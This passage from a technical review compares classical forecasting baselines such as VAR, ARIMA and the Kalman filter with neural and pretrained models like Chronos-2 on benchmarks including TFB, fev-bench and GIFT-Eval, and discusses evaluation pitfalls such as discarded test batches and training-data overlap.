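Qiu and colleagues refit their statistical methods, but not the networks, as the forecast origin moves forward. They tried up to eight sets of settings for each method and kept the best result. They do not report the VAR's lag order or mention any seasonal terms, so its poor results could be due to the specification as much as to the type of model.

ETTm1 is the clearest case. It has 57,600 steps and only seven series, so a VAR should have no trouble estimating its coefficients. But the data are quarter-hourly, so a VAR with a few lags uses only the last hour or so. The linear regression, which used a window of at least 96 steps (one day), had an MAE of 0.393, closing 85 per cent of the gap between the VAR and the best network. A longer window or a daily profile would therefore probably have helped the VAR a great deal.

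On Traffic, the VAR's MSE falls as the horizon grows, from 2.355 over the first 96 hours to 1.113 over all 720. These averages imply an MSE of about 1.15 for hours 97 to 192 and 0.87 for hours 337 to 720. Always forecasting the training mean would give an MSE of roughly 1, so the VAR was worse than a constant for the first few days. Each lag adds 743,044 coefficients, and the pattern suggests that badly estimated coefficients produced large swings that later died out.

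On ZafNoo, a dataset of 11 environmental series, the VAR's average error at 96 steps was above 10^229. To get that large, the error must grow by a factor of roughly 240 at every step, which suggests a numerical failure. Checking the eigenvalues after fitting would have caught it, and a fallback forecast would have given a usable score.

The VAR's rank also depends on the error measure. On METR-LA at 96 steps, it ranks tenth by MAE but fifth by MSE, where it is ahead of three of the five transformers, including Crossformer. This pattern is expected from a model that forecasts the mean when traffic speeds occasionally drop sharply.

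### ARIMA and "KF" on single series

The benchmark also has 8,068 single series, of which 5,163 have fewer than 300 observations. Each method trains on one series at a time. Linear regression had the lowest percentage error on 929 series, more than any other method. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to there being too little data for deep networks. But the regression's forecasts diverged on some series, which made its average scaled error extremely large.

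ARIMA had the lowest percentage error on 580 series. On the 4,951 series without strong seasonality, its average scaled error was 1.496, second only to the network TimesNet at 1.478. ARIMA was again weaker on the seasonal series, where it needs seasonal terms. Its average scaled error on those 3,117 series was 2.830, about twice TimesNet's 1.446.

A separate entry is labelled "KF", for Kalman filter. Its only description is a citation of Andrew Harvey's book on structural time series models, which split a series into components such as a level, a slope and a seasonal pattern, so it is unclear which model the filter ran on. KF did much worse than ARIMA, with scaled errors of 9.002 on the seasonal series and 3.318 on the others. The ARIMA entry, not KF, is the relevant evidence about ARIMA models fitted by exact likelihood.

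### Dropping the last batch

Programs usually process test windows in batches, and some discard the last batch if it is incomplete. Qiu and colleagues measured the effect on ETTh2, an hourly electricity dataset, with a look-back window of 512 steps and a horizon of 336, which leaves 2,033 test windows. A batch size of one discards none of them, while a batch size of 512 discards 497, almost a quarter.

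| Batch size | Windows discarded | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4203 | 0.4874 | 0.4120 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.4138 | 0.4831 | 0.4084 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.3999 | 0.4726 | 0.4022 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.3750 | 0.4539 | 0.3921 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.3483 | 0.4251 | 0.3736 |

FEDformer, another transformer, has the lowest error on the full set of 2,033 test windows, but PatchTST does better than FEDformer if the last 49 windows (2.4 per cent) are discarded. Those windows must have been unusually hard, since the averages imply that PatchTST's error on them was about 1.25, three times its overall figure. A VAR or ARIMA model does not need batches, so an evaluator would normally score it on all the windows. Comparing that score with a network's published result that omits the last windows would be unfair to the classical model, because only its score would include the hardest days.

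### Which data suit a classical model

The VAR did well only when it had many observations for each series. All its top-five places in the table come from datasets with at most seven series. A one-lag VAR of Wike2000 has 2,001 coefficients per equation but fewer than 800 observations to estimate them from, so least squares has no unique solution. A short sample gives a classical model an advantage over a network only if the classical model has few coefficients.

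A strong trend helps some linear models too. Qiu and colleagues found that DLinear, NLinear and similar methods did best on data with a rising trend or sudden shifts, while transformers did best on seasonal and nonlinear data. ARIMA had the lowest percentage error on 9.5 per cent of the univariate series with a trend and 4.6 per cent of the rest. On FRED-MD, which has the strongest trend of the 25 datasets, NLinear came first but the VAR came last. The trend did not make up for the VAR having to model 107 series with only 728 months of data.

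The third condition is that the dynamics are close to linear. This covers more cases than one might expect because, as Beretta (2026) explains in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, Wold's theorem implies that an autoregression with enough lags can approximate any stationary process that has no perfectly predictable part. The theorem does not determine how many lags or observations this takes. Beretta's example of a process that is hard to approximate this way is a particle that moves at random in a one-dimensional box and bounces off the walls. The particle follows a random walk away from the walls, but no linear equation describes the bounces.

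A linear model's point forecasts are nearly optimal even for this process. With walls at -1 and 1 and steps with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best linear forecast from the current position has a mean squared error at most about 2.5 per cent above the lowest possible at every horizon, because the particle spends most of its time away from the walls. The forecast intervals are a bigger problem, because when the particle is at 0.9, a 95 per cent interval for its next position extends to about 1.1, which is outside the box.

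A VAR can look even better than this in simulations. If the data come from a VAR and the analyst fits the right number of lags, the forecasts are worse than ideal only because the coefficients have to be estimated. With five series, two lags and 1,000 observations, this adds about 1 per cent to the one-step error variance. Near-ideal forecasts in such a test show that the estimation works, but not that real data are linear.

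### Forecasting without fitting

Since TFB appeared, pretrained models have changed the comparison. Developers train one large network on millions of series, and users then apply it to new series without fitting anything. This is zero-shot forecasting. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, describe a model of this kind from Amazon with 120 million parameters. It makes a forecast in four steps:

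1. Subtract each series' mean, divide by its standard deviation, and apply the inverse hyperbolic sine, which compresses extreme values. A reading 20 standard deviations above the mean becomes 3.7.
2. Cut each series into patches of 16 time steps and convert every patch into a vector, with markers for missing values.
3. Pass the vectors through layers that alternate between two kinds of weighted average, one across the patches of a single series and one across related series at the same time.
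4. Output 21 quantiles for each future step, such as the value that the outcome should stay below 90 per cent of the time.

Like Chronos-2, a VAR forecasts from weighted sums of past values, but its weights are coefficients estimated from the series being forecast. Chronos-2 computes its weights from the recent history, up to 8,192 steps, each time it makes a forecast. That history therefore serves the same purpose as a VAR's training data.

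Collections of real multivariate series are scarce, so all of Chronos-2's multivariate training data are simulated. Some come from random VARs, so the model was trained on the kind of process a VAR describes. A version trained only on simulated data did nearly as well on a broad benchmark as the standard first-stage model, with an average error reduction of 32.9 per cent compared with 35.2 per cent.

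### Current scores

This work relies mainly on two benchmarks, fev-bench and GIFT-Eval. Fev-bench has 100 tasks, 68 of which involve several target series or additional variables (covariates). GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks with longer, more frequently sampled series. *t0* (2026), a paper on another pretrained model, points out that GIFT-Eval scores each series separately. Ansari and colleagues also use Chronos-Bench-II, whose 27 tasks mostly have short histories, averaging fewer than 300 steps.

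The main summary is the skill score, the percentage by which a method reduces the error of the seasonal naive forecast, averaged geometrically across tasks. If a method halves the error on one task and raises it by 25 per cent on another, the error ratios are 0.5 and 1.25, their geometric mean is 0.79, and the skill score is 21 per cent. The table gives skill scores for point forecasts, based on scaled absolute error.

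| Method | fev-bench | GIFT-Eval | Chronos-Bench-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 35.5 | 30.2 | 26.5 |
| TimesFM-2.5, pretrained | 30.3 | 29.5 | 23.3 |
| TiRex, pretrained | 30.0 | 27.6 | 22.2 |
| PatchTST, trained on each task | 18.4 | 15.1 | 17.7 |
| Ensemble of statistical methods | 15.7 | -52.6 | 19.6 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 11.2 | -7.4 | 16.0 |
| Seasonal naive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On fev-bench, Chronos-2's typical error is 24 per cent lower than the statistical ensemble's and 27 per cent lower than ARIMA's. Failed fits explain little of this gap. ARIMA failed on 10 tasks and the ensemble on 11, and the benchmark scores each failure as a seasonal naive forecast. Leaving those tasks out would raise ARIMA's skill score only from 11.2 to 12.4 and the ensemble's from 15.7 to 17.5. Outdated parameters don't explain the gap either, because the statistical models were refitted for every test window.

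The negative scores on GIFT-Eval probably result from very large errors on a few tasks. The ensemble does worse than the seasonal naive forecast on average, but it wins 36 per cent of its pairwise comparisons with other methods, compared with 29 per cent for the naive forecast. The score caps each error ratio at 100, but a method that hit the cap on seven tasks and was 5 per cent better than the naive forecast on the rest would still score 33 per cent worse overall.

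Classical methods are still most competitive on series with short histories. On Chronos-Bench-II, Chronos-2's error is only 9 per cent lower than the classical ensemble's, and the ensemble beats PatchTST and the two other networks trained on each task. Two hundred observations are too few to train a network from scratch, but a pretrained network has already learned from other series, so a small sample is no longer a reason to expect a classical model to come first.

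The gap between pretrained models and classical baselines is wider for quantile forecasts than for point forecasts. The fev-bench benchmark penalises a 90 per cent quantile nine times as heavily for being too low as for being too high. If the quantile is 100, the loss is 18 for an outcome of 110 and 2 for an outcome of 90. By this measure, Chronos-2 has a skill score of 47.3 and automatic ARIMA 20.6. Automatic exponential smoothing scores -26.8, down from 2.3 on point forecasts.

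Newer models have since caught up with Chronos-2 or passed it. *TiRex-2* (2026) reports that its model and Chronos-2 split the fev-bench tasks almost evenly, 51 per cent to 49, but that its skill score is 1.8 points lower, so Chronos-2 must win by larger margins. In September, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) ranked TimesFM-3 first among 29 methods on fev-bench, followed by two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0. TabPFN-3.5 came sixth. It is a general model for tables with no time-series fine-tuning, and it treats forecasting as a regression on calendar and seasonal features. Its high rank suggests that good calendar features can improve forecasts substantially, and a classical regression can use them too.

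In October, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) grouped the tasks by eight structural features of the series. TimesFM 3.0 ranked first on at least five of the eight features in every set of tasks. On GIFT-Eval's short-horizon tasks, its errors were 26 to 49 per cent lower than those of the best simple rule for each feature. The simple rules in this comparison are the last value, the last seasonal value and two straight-line extrapolations, with no ARIMA model.

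### Vector models among the baselines

The statistical baselines in Ansari and colleagues' three benchmark comparisons are all univariate, so none is a VAR, VARMA or vector ARIMA. In their task list for fev-bench, 35 tasks have several target series, and 15 of those have seven or fewer. A VAR could run on most of these tasks, and a VARMA fitted with a Kalman filter would be feasible on those with few series and enough history.

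One of their case studies forecasts 110 components of German consumer prices 3 and 12 months ahead, once a year from 2021 to 2025. Its baselines do include a vector model, a Bayesian VAR fitted to monthly percentage changes for each division of the price index. Exponential smoothing was the strongest baseline, ahead of the Bayesian VAR. Chronos-2 was about as good as the single-series methods when it forecast each component alone, and better when it forecast related components together. The test has only five starting dates, all during or after the same surge in inflation, so it provides little evidence about calmer periods. No seasonal terms appear in the description of the VAR, although many consumer prices have a yearly pattern.

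Other results from the same paper suggest how much a vector baseline might gain. Without related series and covariates, Chronos-2's skill score on fev-bench falls by about 4 points to roughly 31, still twice the ensemble's. If the whole loss comes from the 68 tasks with related series or covariates, the extra information lowers the error on those tasks by about 9 per cent. Most of Chronos-2's lead must therefore come from forecasting each series better from its own past.

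The type of relationship matters too. When Ansari and colleagues removed simulated series with delayed relationships from the training data, the skill score fell from 35.2 to 33.9. Removing those with simultaneous relationships lowered it to 32.8. These are small differences between single training runs. A VAR forecasts only from delayed relationships, so a regression that uses known future covariates, such as planned promotions, may be a better classical baseline for tasks with simultaneous relationships. However, covariates do not always help, even with a pretrained model. In *t0*, adding them made forecasts worse on 11 of 30 tasks where their future values were known.

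*OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the next 24 hours of hourly steps, heart rate, sleep and workouts from phone and watch data. These series clearly affect one another, but the ARIMA and exponential smoothing models treat each measurement separately. They also learn only from one participant's record, and the median participant contributed eight days. The neural networks use all the measurements together and learn from everyone in the training set.

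| Method | Overall skill score | Workouts only |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 0 | 0 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 5.9 | 24.0 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 14.3 | 31.4 |
| DLinear | 35.9 | 5.5 |
| Chronos-2, zero-shot | 36.4 | 14.8 |

DLinear is linear too, and it nearly matches Chronos-2 overall. The difference between 5.9 and 35.9 therefore reflects pooling data across participants more than it reflects nonlinearity. Exponential smoothing scored highest on workouts. The comparison does not include a VAR that links steps to heart rate with coefficients shared by all participants, which would be an obvious addition.

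### Do classical baselines still tell us anything?

One argument for dropping classical baselines is that they trail pretrained models by a wide margin. A new pretrained model will almost certainly beat automatic ARIMA on fev-bench, so that result cannot show whether the new model is better than TimesFM-3 or Chronos-2. Classical methods are also no longer clearly faster. For 100 series, the median time on fev-bench was 19.5 seconds for automatic ARIMA on a CPU and 0.8 seconds for Chronos-2 on a GPU. Many authors leave classical models out, though few argue openly for doing so. *TS-ICL* (2026), for example, compares its model on fev-bench with the strongest pretrained models available at the time.

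Leaving out classical baselines is riskier for networks trained on one dataset at a time. *Beyond Holistic Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 20,000 evaluations of network components on 13 datasets, but its pool of models includes no VAR or ARIMA. The datasets include NASDAQ and NYSE, on which the VAR had the lowest MAE at TFB's shortest horizon. Ranking the components against one another cannot show whether any of them is more accurate than a small linear model on those two datasets.

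Classical models also cannot have been pretrained on the test data. Chronos-2's training data include the training portions of GIFT-Eval, so *TiRex-2* uses a version of Chronos-2 trained only on simulated data for its zero-shot comparison. On fev-bench, if developers declare that a task's dataset was in their model's training data, the benchmark replaces the model's score on that task with that of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. This works only if the declaration is complete. An ARIMA model fitted to the history of one series needs no such rule, and its score remains comparable from year to year.

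Schuetz and colleagues stress the need for strong simple baselines in health data, mainly because boosted decision trees on hand-made features came close to the best pretrained model when predicting health outcomes. Ansari and colleagues, who developed Chronos-2, advise users to try statistical methods on monthly or less frequent data with short histories. They also suggest recursive methods for live data that need very fast updates, since Chronos-2 has to reprocess the whole history for each new forecast. The Kalman filter is one such recursive method and only has to update its state.

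Benchmarks that score each series and time step separately also don't test joint forecasts, which vector models provide. Chronos-2 returns quantiles for each series and step but no joint distribution, so its output does not show how likely two series are to be high at the same time. A VARMA model gives the full covariance matrix, which a company needs to judge the uncertainty in total demand across its products.

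These benchmarks use automatic classical methods fitted to one series at a time, and the argument that classical baselines are too weak applies most clearly to these methods. In the 2026 traffic audit, adding the time of day to a linear model cut its error by up to 22 per cent. Calendar terms, covariates and a VAR with shrinkage may bring comparable gains on fev-bench. One classical baseline given the same information as the pretrained models would be more informative than several that lack it.
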